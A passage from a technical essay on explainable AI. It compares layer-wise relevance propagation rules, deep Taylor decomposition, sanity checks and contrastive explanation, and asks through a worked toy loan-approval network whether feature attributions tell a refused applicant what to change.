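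In a ReLU network, then, the basic rule gives an analyst no more information than one gradient calculation would. Its relevance scores also jump where the gradient jumps. Suppose one applicant has 1.99 accounts, another has 2.01, and neither has savings. Both have an approval score of 1.99, but the basic rule gives accounts +1.99 for the first applicant and −2.01 for the second, because h2 switches on between those two values.

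Montavon and colleagues consider such jumps a fault. They say nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations, and they propose measuring how fast the explanation can change as the input changes.

### Separating support from opposition

The basic rule also works poorly when a unit's positive and negative inputs almost cancel, because z_j is then close to zero and the proportions z_ij / z_j become very large. Bach and colleagues' ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε. This constant absorbs some of the relevance as it passes back toward the input, and a very large ε absorbs all of it.

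Their αβ-rule deals with positive and negative inputs separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and the analyst chooses α and β so that α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. (The 2015 paper puts a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1, which gives the same family of rules.) The setting α = 1, β = 0, written α1β0, ignores negative inputs. α2β1 doubles the positive part and lets negative inputs reduce the total.

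The α1β0 rule gives all the relevance for the approval score to h1, the only unit that contributes positively, and h1 passes it all to accounts. Under α2β1, h1 gets a relevance of 2 and h2 gets −1. Accounts receive 2 from h1 and −2 from h2, so their relevance is zero.

| Rule applied to the approval score | Accounts | Debt | Savings | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, bias counted | −3 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
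| α2β1, bias counted | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| α2β1, bias left out | +1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| α1β0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(If a unit has no negative inputs, the β term has nothing to divide. The table then passes all of the unit's relevance to its positive inputs.)

Every row adds up to 1. All four versions also agree on the refusal score, giving 1.5 to debt. Accounts are harder to score because they raise approval through h1 and lower it through h2. The α1β0 rule ignores the effect through h2 at the output layer. The basic rule includes it, but counts all three units of accounts against approval at double weight, although the first two never activate h2. It then credits the difference to the bias.

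The two signs fit different comparisons. If the applicant had no accounts, the approval score would fall from 1 to 0, which matches the +1. One more account would lower the score by 1, and one fewer would raise it by 1. Extending that rate over all three accounts gives −3. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but someone who sees only a number can't tell which comparison it belongs to.

The +1 for accounts also only repeats the class score. Approval does not depend on debt, and savings are zero, so any rule that divides the whole score among the features, and gives nothing to features that are zero or have no effect, must give accounts exactly 1.

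There are still practical reasons to prefer the αβ-rules. The α1β0 rule gives the accounts feature +1.99 for both applicants on either side of two accounts, so its score doesn't jump there. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) reports that α2β1 gives sharp heatmaps for a wide range of networks. Montavon and colleagues say that α2β1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. These observations describe how the heatmaps look and behave, and they don't settle which comparison a reader needs.

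### Sensitivity divides a different quantity

An older way to score features is sensitivity analysis, which usually takes the square of the gradient:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

For the approval score, this gives accounts 1, debt 0 and savings 4. These add up to 5, the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes around this applicant. Sensitivity analysis divides this total among the features, not the score itself, which is 1. Montavon and colleagues use an image of a car to explain how relevance propagation differs. Sensitivity analysis shows what changes would make the image more like a car or less like one, while relevance propagation is meant to show what makes it a car.

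Savings have the highest sensitivity but no relevance, because this applicant has no savings and adding some would strongly change the network's output. Samek and colleagues show a similar case in a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, where adding motorbike-like shapes would raise the "scooter" score, while LRP highlights the scooter. They consider the LRP heatmap better, and it probably is for showing what supports the present score. Sensitivity scores also lose their sign when squared, so they don't show that savings raise the approval score and accounts lower it.

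### Root points and deep Taylor decomposition

LRP rules need some justification beyond good-looking heatmaps, and its developers found one in Taylor expansion. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus its gradient times the distance moved. If the chosen point x̃ is a root, where the score is zero, the score at x is approximately

f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

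and each term can serve as the relevance of one feature.

The result depends on the root. With no savings, the approval score reaches zero at four accounts. Taking that point as the root gives accounts a relevance of (−1) × (3 − 4) = +1. This is the same number as under the α1β0 rule, but it now compares the applicant's three accounts with four instead of zero. If savings could be negative, as with an overdraft, the nearest root would be 3.2 accounts and savings of −0.4, and the relevance would be 0.2 for accounts and 0.8 for savings.

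In a deep network, the nearest root may be an image that looks the same as the original, so the differences mean nothing to a viewer. The search for a root can also fail, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids searching for a root of the whole network by applying the Taylor expansion to one unit at a time.

The derivation assumes that the relevance of unit j is its output times a positive constant, R_j = a_j·c_j. Since a_j is a ReLU of the layer below, the relevance is one too:

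R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i·w_ij·c_j + b_j·c_j)

The root comes from shrinking all the inputs with positive weights together until this expression reaches zero. The first-order terms at that root are the shares of the α1β0 rule. The argument extends to the next layer down only if R_i = a_i·c_i, with c_i again positive and roughly constant. Samek and colleagues argue that this holds because c_i depends on a_i only through two nested sums, which dilute its influence. The biases should also be zero or negative.

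The loan network is too small for such dilution. The constant for h1 is its relevance divided by its output, which is 1/3 for an applicant with three accounts but would be 1 with two accounts and 0 with four. A large network may come much closer to the assumption, but the derivation does not establish that any particular network does.

### Why zero savings can still be relevant

All the rules so far multiply by the input's own value, so savings of zero get zero relevance however much weight the network gives them. Some deep Taylor rules for the input layer work differently. For inputs that can take any real value, Montavon and colleagues list the rule

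R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i w_ij²) · R_j

which uses only the weights. Accounts and savings feed h1 with weights of 1 and 2. If h1 has a relevance of 1, accounts get 0.2 and savings get 0.8.

The rule measures from the nearest point where h1 is zero, which is 2.4 accounts and savings of −1.2. Compared with that overdraft, having no savings counts in the applicant's favour. A bank that records overdrafts as negative savings could reasonably use this rule, but it is the wrong choice for the loan network as defined, where savings can't be negative. Debt still gets no relevance, because an input can only receive relevance from units it feeds, and debt doesn't feed h1.

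For pixels with a fixed range, another rule measures each pixel's value from the lowest allowed value where the weight is positive and from the highest where it is negative. A pixel with an input value of zero can then receive relevance if zero lies between those limits.

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) write in *Explainable Deep Learning* that LRP users have to supply a root, and that the choice of root changes how the heatmap looks. Bach and colleagues, however, present it as an advantage that LRP needs no point other than the input. In practice the user picks a rule and never sees a root, but under the deep Taylor interpretation each rule has its own roots built in. A refused applicant who receives such a heatmap would need to know what their application is being compared with.

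### An objection to the theory

Sixt and Landgraf examine whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules. They prove that a valid root must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the connected set of points around the input that share its gradient. Working layer by layer does not enlarge that region. Even the loan network breaks this condition, because the α1β0 rule puts the root for h1 at zero accounts, while the applicant's region ends at two.

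Sixt and Landgraf also tested a ReLU network with three layers of ten units and random weights. They computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradient at each root with that at the input. For each of the four rules they tried, some roots had a different gradient and so lay in another region. Some roots even gave the same network output as the original input, although a root is supposed to account for that output. The network was untrained, but they only needed one network on which the theory fails.

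Their more general argument is that the explanation depends on which roots the user chooses. If the roots stay fixed within each linear region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is close to the method it was meant to improve on. If the roots vary with the input, the formula also includes their rate of change, which can take any value, so a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. By contrast, four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, another way to divide a prediction.

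Smooth activation functions would remove the problem of small regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how long chains of these derivatives behave. They also criticise a 2019 overview of LRP by several of its developers. The overview advises users to inspect the layers of their network and ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable, but an understandable heatmap may still be wrong about the network.

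With this objection, we lose one reason to trust the rules. But the heatmap from a poorly derived rule could still pick out the features that matter, so we need to test whether it does.

### Pixel-flipping

The standard test of relevance scores, pixel-flipping, removes features one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the class score at each step until no features remain. If the relevance scores are good, the class score should drop quickly at first. Researchers summarise the result as the area under the curve of class scores, where a smaller area is better.

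Montavon and colleagues illustrate this test on a handwritten digit by setting patches of 4 × 4 pixels to black. The score falls faster when the deep Taylor rules determine which patches to black out than when sensitivity analysis or a simple Taylor decomposition does. Samek and colleagues report that LRP also beats sensitivity analysis on ImageNet photographs. For text, the equivalent of blacking out a patch is replacing the numbers that represent a word with zeros.

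The result of this test depends on what "remove" means. In the loan network, we could remove the applicant's three accounts by setting the number to 0. The approval score would then fall from 1 to 0, which supports the α1β0 rule's +1. If we instead changed the number to 2, the average that the previous section assumed for past applicants, the score would rise from 1 to 2, which supports the basic rule's negative sign. So we can't use the test to choose between the two rules until we choose a replacement value.

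A photograph with black squares is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the network has lost the evidence for the class or because it handles strange images badly. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping altered images as close to real data as possible. Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic alterations among the hidden choices that lead to implausible attributions.

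Montavon and colleagues also recommend using pixel-flipping to choose the LRP rule for each layer. This is sensible for an engineer who wants the most selective heatmap. But if a user chooses a rule because it does well on pixel-flipping, a good pixel-flipping result is no longer independent evidence for the rule.

### Randomising the network

A different test changes the network instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation is only useful for debugging if it depends on what the network has learned, which is stored in its weights. They replace the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer until the whole network is random or in a single layer at a time. If the heatmap depends on the trained weights, it should change. In a related test, they compare a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

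The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the heatmaps by rank correlation and two measures of visual structure. They found that guided backpropagation and a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, were largely independent of the weights and the labels. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative signals as it moves backward through the network. It isn't an LRP rule, but the LRP rule α1β0 similarly ignores negative inputs.

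*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examines eight methods and reports that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights. The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients, one of these methods, fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The results also depended on how the random weights were drawn.

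Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain in *When Explanations Lie* why the α1β0 rule has the same problem in deep networks. The rule never assigns negative shares, and each layer mixes relevance from different units. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while unit B passes 40% to the A below and 60% to the B below. One class starts with all its relevance at A, and another starts with all of it at B.

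| Layers passed | Class that starts at A | Class that starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% / 30% | 40% / 60% |
| 2 | 61% / 39% | 52% / 48% |
| 3 | 58.3% / 41.7% | 55.6% / 44.4% |

After ten layers, the two classes would agree to within a thousandth of a percentage point. The shares depend on the input and the weights but not on the class being explained. The product of the matrices of shares approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of each other. Only the overall size can still differ between classes, and the usual rescaling of heatmaps removes that difference.

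In a deep image classifier, the heatmap for "cat" can end up the same as the heatmap for "dog", and replacing the weights in the last layers with random ones doesn't change it. Such a heatmap can't help anyone change an input from one class to the other. The basic rule avoids this problem because it also passes on negative shares, as do methods that use the true gradient. The loan network avoids it because it has too few layers and its two classes don't share any hidden units.

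### The replies and a replication

Others had already seen signs of this. Montavon and colleagues recommended using few fully connected layers (layers in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer), because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many units there. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf cite several earlier papers that noticed that heatmaps hardly change between classes and proposed fixes without identifying the cause.

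Arras and colleagues defended the α1β0 rule in 2022 with a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each paired with a question. Because the scenes were artificial, they knew which object each question was about. The rule's heatmaps highlighted that object particularly well. They suggested that the convergence might only be a problem in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of the same type, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but highlighted different objects when they changed the question. They attribute this to the design of the network, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The question can therefore influence the heatmap even if the final layers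 do not.

Their replication shows how both results can be true. The heatmap highlights the object in question but does not depend on the network's answer about it. If someone altered the final layers so that the network output "sphere" for every cube, the heatmap would stay the same. An evaluation that only checks whether the heatmap highlights the right object would miss this.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of the randomisation test depend on the data. When images contain several objects but only one determines the label, such as a digit next to a geometric shape, guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both pass the test and highlight the object that matters. In many ordinary photographs, the main object also has the strongest edges, so a trained and a random network might produce similar maps for that reason alone. Failing the test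 on photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. The objection to the α1β0 rule's shares still stands, because it holds for any data.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that methods that modify backpropagation produce maps of the input information the network used for its decision, rather than scores of the inputs. That would explain why these methods have helped to detect spurious correlations despite failing the randomisation test. It would also mean that the values in such a map are not shares of a prediction.

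### Mixing rules by layer

A common fix is to use different rules in different parts of a network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and α1β0 in the convolutional layers below, where each unit responds to a small patch of the previous layer. The heatmaps then changed with the class. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* takes the same approach to tissue images, using the ε-rule in the fully connected layer and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

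Sixt and Landgraf consider this an incomplete improvement. If the last convolutional layer has a grid of 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can make each of the 64 blocks of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but the pattern inside each block still hardly depends on the later convolutional layers. A mixed heatmap can therefore show roughly where the evidence for one class lies, but its fine detail is less reliable. The repair also relies on convolutional layers mixing little information between distant parts of an image. Tabular data like the loan application has no spatial layout.

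### Transformers

The αβ-rule and the basic rule apply to units that add up separate contributions from their inputs and then apply a function to the sum. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain steps that don't have this form. In the attention step, each output is a weighted sum of numbers called values. The network computes both the weights and the values from the input, so this step multiplies two quantities that depend on the input.

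Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, which gives 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, a total of 4 when there is only 2 to divide. We can restore conservation by treating the weight as a fixed number and giving the full 2 to the value. The explanation then covers the information the network took from a position in the text, but not why it attended to that position. Alternatively, we can give 1 to each factor, so that some relevance also flows back through the calculation of the weight.

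Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem by making relevance disappear. They rescale their inputs to a standard size, so doubling all the inputs barely changes the output, and the products of gradient and input add up to roughly zero. Treating the scaling factor as a constant avoids this loss. The problem arose before transformers, in some image classifiers with normalisation layers. Montavon and colleagues report that Bach and colleagues ignored these layers when passing relevance down, and that a later method used a local Taylor expansion instead.

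Sixt and Landgraf cite a 2022 extension of LRP to transformers by Ali and colleagues that aims to restore conservation. Conservation can rule out a total of 4 in the attention example, but it doesn't determine whether the value should receive 2 or 1, because both divisions add up to the right amount.

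## Why does neither say how to move a prediction to another class?

The refused applicant, who has three accounts, a debt of 1.5 and no savings, would get the loan with a modest change to any one of these three inputs.

| Feature changed, others fixed | Network approves at | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | between 1.5 and 2.5 | just over 0.5 fewer |
| Debt | below 1 | just over 0.5 less |
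| Savings | above 0.25 | just over 0.25 more |

Combinations work too, such as a debt of 1.2 with savings of 0.15. All of these are corrections as Zhang and colleagues define them. Neither a class prototype nor a set of relevance scores contains any of them.

### What a correction has to specify

To move a prediction to another class, a person needs to know which features to change, in which direction and by how much. The change also has to lead to the class they want, and they have to be able to make it.

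A change can be too large as well as too small. If the applicant closes one account, the approval score rises to 2 and the network approves. If they close two, the score falls back to 1 and the network refuses. This also happens in models trained on real data. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes a refused applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. With everything else unchanged, the model would approve them if they used less than 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%. They would therefore get the loan at 66% but not at 55%. An applicant who knew only that they should use less of their credit could easily stop between the two approved ranges.

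The wanted class matters more when there are more than two classes, because lowering the score of the present class can move the prediction to a third class instead. Suppose the bank adds a third outcome, referral to a loan officer, with a fixed score of 1.2. The applicant is still refused, and the refusal score still comes entirely from debt. If they cut their debt below 1.2, the prediction changes to referral. Cutting debt alone can never get this applicant approved, since the approval score stays at 1.

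What a person can do has to come from outside the network, because nothing in the weights records that people can't get younger. Cheon and colleagues list several kinds of constraint for a lending model:

- Age cannot change by choice.
- A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear.
- The number of late payments has to be a whole number.
- A person can't have a savings balance without a savings account.
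- A longer account history makes the person older too.

Zhang and colleagues handled this by choosing in advance which features could change. Their mortgage network has 21 inputs, and they let the search change five: the interest rate, the credit score, the debt-to-income ratio, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, and the type of property. They put a large penalty on changing the type of property, because the applicant would have to buy a different home.

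### What the applicant can take from a prototype

The approval prototype, computed earlier with a penalty of 0.1‖x‖², has two accounts, no debt and savings of 10. Subtracting the applicant's values from the prototype's gives three changes: one account fewer, 1.5 less debt and 10 more savings. All three are in the right direction, and an applicant who made them all would get the loan. The main problem is the amounts, since savings of 10 are forty times what the applicant needs. Any one of the changes would also be enough on its own.

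Even the directions of change this prototype suggests are right partly by luck, since it has no debt only because of the penalty. The more realistic prototype, built with a model of past applicants, has a debt of 2. An applicant who copied it would borrow more, which raises the refusal score. They would still get the loan because that prototype's savings of 4 outweigh the extra debt, but the advice about debt would be wrong.

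An applicant who could also query the network would do better. They could move in a straight line from their own application towards the first prototype and stop as soon as the prediction changed to approval. That happens just over 2% of the way along, at about 2.98 accounts, a debt of 1.47 and savings of 0.22. So a prototype can serve as a destination for a search, but it doesn't show where to stop. Any other approved application, including a real one, could also serve as the destination. With photographs, the points along the line are blends of two pictures and may not show anything recognisable.

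### What the applicant can take from relevance scores

Relevance scores give some guidance here. All the rules in the previous section attribute the refusal score of 1.5 to debt, and lowering debt does lower that score, so an applicant could sensibly take the attribution as a reason to repay some of the loan.

Relevance scores are less useful for working out how much to change a feature. The relevance of 1.5 measures how much the refusal score would fall if the debt were removed entirely, but the applicant only needs to cut the debt by slightly more than 0.5. If we assume that relevance is proportional to the feature, a debt of 1.5 with a relevance of 1.5 implies one point per unit, so the debt has to fall by 0.5 to close the 0.5 gap between the scores. This works only because debt affects just one score, and does so linearly.

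The same calculation fails for accounts. Under the α1β0 rule, three accounts have a relevance of +1, or a third of a point each. To gain half a point, the applicant would open one and a half more accounts, but the approval score would then fall from 1 to −0.5. Under the basic rule, the relevance of −3 gives the right direction and the right minimum change, half an account fewer, but it doesn't show that closing two accounts is too many.

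Savings need the smallest change of the three, yet both rules give them zero relevance because the applicant has none. Ignoring what is absent makes sense for a photograph, where a viewer wants to know which visible things mattered, but a refused applicant's best option may well be to add something missing. Cheon and colleagues give a small invented example in which a person with three loans and no guarantor is refused, and finding a guarantor always leads to approval, whatever the number of loans. If the missing guarantor is coded as 0, any rule that multiplies by the feature's value gives it zero relevance.

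Cheon and colleagues also write that people expect a feature with an attribution score of zero to have no effect on the prediction, however much it changes. In the loan network, savings has a score of zero, but changing it can change the prediction. A reader who relies on the score will therefore rule out changing savings, which is the easiest correction.

Some of these failures come from particular rules, and a different rule or reference point might avoid them. Two papers prove more general limits, which the next section covers. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) examines whether a user can tell from a feature's score whether to raise or lower that feature. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, 2022) examines whether scores that support recourse can also be stable.

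### How often the listed features help real applicants

Lenders in the United States must give people they refuse credit the principal reasons for the refusal, and Cheon and colleagues report that companies commonly pick these reasons by attribution score. The two usual methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions near one input and uses its parameters as scores. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by treating the features as players in a cooperative game.

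Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four highest-scoring features for each person the models refused. They then checked every permitted change to each listed feature to see whether that change alone could lead to approval. (Where changing one feature necessarily alters another, as account history alters age, the check included both changes.) The results for logistic regression, their simplest model, are as follows.

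| Dataset | Refused people whom one change could help | LIME lists a helpful feature | SHAP lists a helpful feature | SHAP, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| german | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| givemecredit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The first column of percentages shows the most that any list of this kind could achieve. On the heloc data, 22.2% of refused people could not get approval by any permitted change, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. So although 77.3% of SHAP's lists contain no helpful feature, a perfect method would still fail for most of these people. On the german data, the shortfall is mostly due to SHAP, because nearly three quarters of refused people could get approval by changing a single feature, and SHAP listed that feature for none of them.

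This is partly because only 9 of the 36 features in the german data can change. Restricting SHAP to changeable features helps a good deal, as the last column shows, but in that dataset it still misses more than half of the people who could have been helped.

The test is somewhat harsh because it counts a list as unhelpful even if changing two of its features together would work. It is also lenient because it excludes only changes that are impossible for everyone, not those that are out of reach for a particular person. It didn't include LRP or deep networks, so the percentages don't carry over to the heatmaps discussed earlier. They do show that changing a feature with high attribution often doesn't help, even in a model as simple as logistic regression.

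Another test on the givemecredit data used a model built from decision trees and kept continuous features such as income as they were. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP's explanations, but changing income alone could lead to approval in only 20.6% of those. The required direction was sometimes the opposite of what people would expect. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. Cheon and colleagues then counted features that people could use without further instructions, meaning features for which the obvious direction works and going further does no harm. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP or LIME contained at least one such feature.

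### How close a prototype is to a correction

The prototype search needs surprisingly little alteration to produce a correction. With Montavon and colleagues' penalty on the distance from a particular input x₀ in place of the original penalty, the search in the loan network maximises

approval score − η‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the refused applicant and η sets the strength of the pull. For η of at least 0.5, the best input has 3 − 1/(2η) accounts and savings of 1/η. Debt stays at 1.5, because the approval score does not depend on it.

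| η | Accounts | Savings | Approval score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | approved |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | approved |
| 4 | 2.875 | 0.25 | 1.625 | approved |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | tie |
| 10 | 2.95 | 0.1 | 1.25 | refused |
| 100 | 2.995 | 0.01 | 1.025 | refused |

The approval score of the result is 1 + 2.5/η, so the network approves it when η is below 5 and refuses it above 5. At η = 4, the search already gives a small correction. As η grows further, the result approaches the applicant's application, which is why Montavon and colleagues turned to relevance scores instead.

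A different restriction avoids this. We can drop η and look for the input that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² subject to margin(x) > 0

The applicant's own application has a margin of −0.5, so it can never be the answer. However close to the applicant we want to stay, the search must return a changed application. The solution lies just beyond the nearest point on the decision boundary, which has 2.917 accounts, a debt of 1.417 and savings of 0.167. Debt now changes too, because the margin depends on both scores. We infer from the formula that this small alteration turns a prototype search into a search for corrections, but Montavon and colleagues do not claim this.

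An analyst could get the same result for one applicant by choosing η well, but the right value depends on how far that applicant is from approval. If the debt were 1.1 instead of 1.5, any η below 25 would give an approved input, and η = 4 would produce a far larger change than necessary. If the debt were 3, η would have to be below 1.25, so η = 4 would leave the applicant refused. Requiring the class to change adjusts the search to each applicant automatically.

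The version with the log probability of approval behaves similarly, except that the search also lowers debt. The prediction changes at η = 3, where the prototype is exactly the nearest point on the boundary. A prototype and a minimal correction can thus lie on the same path and differ only in the strength of the pull.

There was a reason not to search for the smallest class-changing edit to a photograph. The nearest image that changes the class can be an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original and teaches the viewer nothing. The viewer also has no need to know how to turn a photograph of a boat into one of a car. For a loan application, both the change and its size matter to the applicant, who has to make it. The search would still need constraints on what is possible, because the minimal correction above includes closing a twelfth of an account.

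### Were the methods asking a different question?

A defender can accept all this and reply that neither prototypes nor relevance scores were meant to find corrections. In Montavon and colleagues' terms, a relevance score is meant to answer "what makes this image a car?", not what would make it more or less of one.

Philosophers have studied the difference between these questions under the name of contrastive explanation. Many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", where "this" is the fact and "that" is the foil, the alternative that didn't happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that the foil determines which causes explain the fact. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when another country with the same drought does not. India's lack of food reserves might explain that. On his account,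 we explain a contrast by finding a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the case of the foil.

The applicant's situation is similar to Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke. Even a complete explanation of the smoke might not help the owner, because many of its causes also make the car run normally, and removing one could stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to help with the repair.

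The applicant can ask contrastive questions by comparing themselves with other people. Suppose one neighbour has three accounts, no savings and a debt of 0.9, and another has three accounts, savings of 0.3 and a debt of 1.5. The network approves both. Debt explains why it approved the first neighbour but refused the applicant, and savings explain the difference from the second. Both answers are correct, and each gives the applicant a change that would reverse the refusal. The relevance scores for the refusal point to debt but not to savings.

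Comparing relevance scores between people doesn't reliably repair this. Under the α1β0 rule, the second neighbour's approval score of 1.6 divides into 1.33 for accounts and 0.27 for savings. The applicant had 1 for accounts and 0 for savings. Accounts thus seem to account for more of the difference than savings do, although both people have three. (The basic rule gets this one right, with no change for accounts and 0.6 for savings.)

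A prototype is also a poor point of comparison for a contrastive explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) quotes Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. The prototype with savings of 10 differs from the applicant in every feature, much like Zhang and colleagues' billionaire, while the second neighbour differs in only one.

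### How much of the objection survives

The defence would fail if every explanation were contrastive, because there would be no plain question "what makes this a car?" that a relevance score could be used to answer. Miller comes close to this view. After surveying more than 250 publications, he concludes that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. He also argues that showing the causes of a decision is attribution, which is not enough to explain it.

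This is contested. Miller reports the view of Van Bouwel and Weber that some questions about plain facts have no hidden foil, and that people typically ask these out of curiosity but ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which recommends contrastive explanation for people affected by algorithmic decisions, also notes that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that a special theory of contrasts is necessary.

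Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, argues that the two sides have little left to disagree about. He treats a contrastive explanation as part of a full explanation, which would cover everything that made a difference to the fact. Nobody gives that full explanation, so every actual explanation covers only some contrasts. He cites the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explained why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

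If Gijsbers is right, relevance scores have their own foil. Under the deep Taylor interpretation, they explain why a class score has its present value rather than zero. The applicant wants to know why refusal scored higher than approval. Debt is part of both explanations, so the scores help somewhat. But the applicant can get the loan without the refusal score reaching zero. The approval score only has to exceed the refusal score, and savings can bring that about.

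The defence therefore rebuts the charge that these methods fail at their own task, but not the narrower claim of Zhang and colleagues that they don't show how to change the prediction. Anyone who replies that the methods address a different question accepts that claim. The defence is also weaker for a lender that sends applicants a list of high-scoring features, since the lender has chosen to give that list to people who may be asking how to change the prediction.

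Such a list can still be useful. Lipton points out that repair is only one reason to ask why. According to Cheon and colleagues, the American rules on credit refusals are also meant to expose discrimination and to let people correct false information. If the bank has recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, the applicant can see from a high relevance score for debt which entry to check.

A contrastive explanation also does not amount to instructions for changing a prediction. It can identify the feature that made the difference without giving the amount of change needed, and the feature may be one that nobody can change. Cheon and colleagues construct a model that predicts repayment from whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model approves people under 60 with that much in savings and refuses everyone else. If a 65-year-old with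 ample savings asks why the model refused them and approved a 40-year-old with the same savings, the correct answer is their age. They may be able to contest the decision on that basis, but saving more will not change it.

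## Can a relevance score be made to say what to change?

The relevance scores discussed so far each explain one class score, but the refused applicant needs the approval score to exceed the refusal score. One fix is to explain the margin between the two scores. Others are to subtract one class's heatmap from another's, or to compare the applicant with people the network approved. Each fix corrects some of the errors described earlier, but two papers from 2022 prove limits on what such scores can achieve.

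### Explaining the margin

The gradient of the margin has the right sign for all three features. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by each rate also gives the right amounts, as the first row of the table shows.

| | Accounts | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works alone | just over 0.5 fewer | just over 0.5 less | just over 0.25 more |
| Gradient of the margin | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Relevance for the margin, basic rule | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
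| Relevance for the margin, α1β0 | +1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The amounts are right because the decision boundary happens to lie in the same linear piece of the network as the applicant. If the applicant's debt were 3, the gradient would be the same but the gap would be 2, so the calculated change would be to close two accounts. Closing the first would narrow the gap to 1, but closing the second would widen it to 2 again, because the approval score is highest when the applicant has two accounts. No number of accounts would get this applicant the loan. The gradient doesn't show this, or that the original applicant would be refused again with fewer than 1.5 accounts.

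The last two rows of the table give each feature's relevance for approval minus its relevance for refusal. Under the basic rule, the bias receives +4, and the four numbers add up to the margin of −0.5. The signs for accounts and debt are now right. Savings still get zero because the basic rule multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which is zero here. The same multiplication makes accounts look twice as important as debt, although the applicant would have to change each by the same amount. Under α1β0, accounts keep their +1 because combining the classes does not correct a sign that was already misleading.

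### Subtracting one heatmap from another

Researchers who work with photographs had a different reason to subtract heatmaps. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to three ImageNet classifiers, using α1β0 in every layer but the first. They made heatmaps for the three most probable classes of each image, and one for ten classes that they picked at random from the top hundred. All four heatmaps were almost identical. Their explanation is that a unit that is inactive for an image receives no relevance whichever class the analyst asks about, so the pattern is largely the same for every class. (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's explanation, that relevance mixes from layer to layer, is compatible with this one.)

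Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second heatmap for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra", and keeps only the positive part of the difference:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite)

In one version of contrastive LRP, the opposite concept is all the other classes together, and the zebra score is divided equally among them before it goes back through the network. In the other version, the opposite concept is the zebra output with the signs of its incoming weights reversed. The heatmaps for the zebra and its opposite start with the same total, so subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they have in common without any rescaling. On photographs that contain zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlights both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP highlights only the animal that matches the class.

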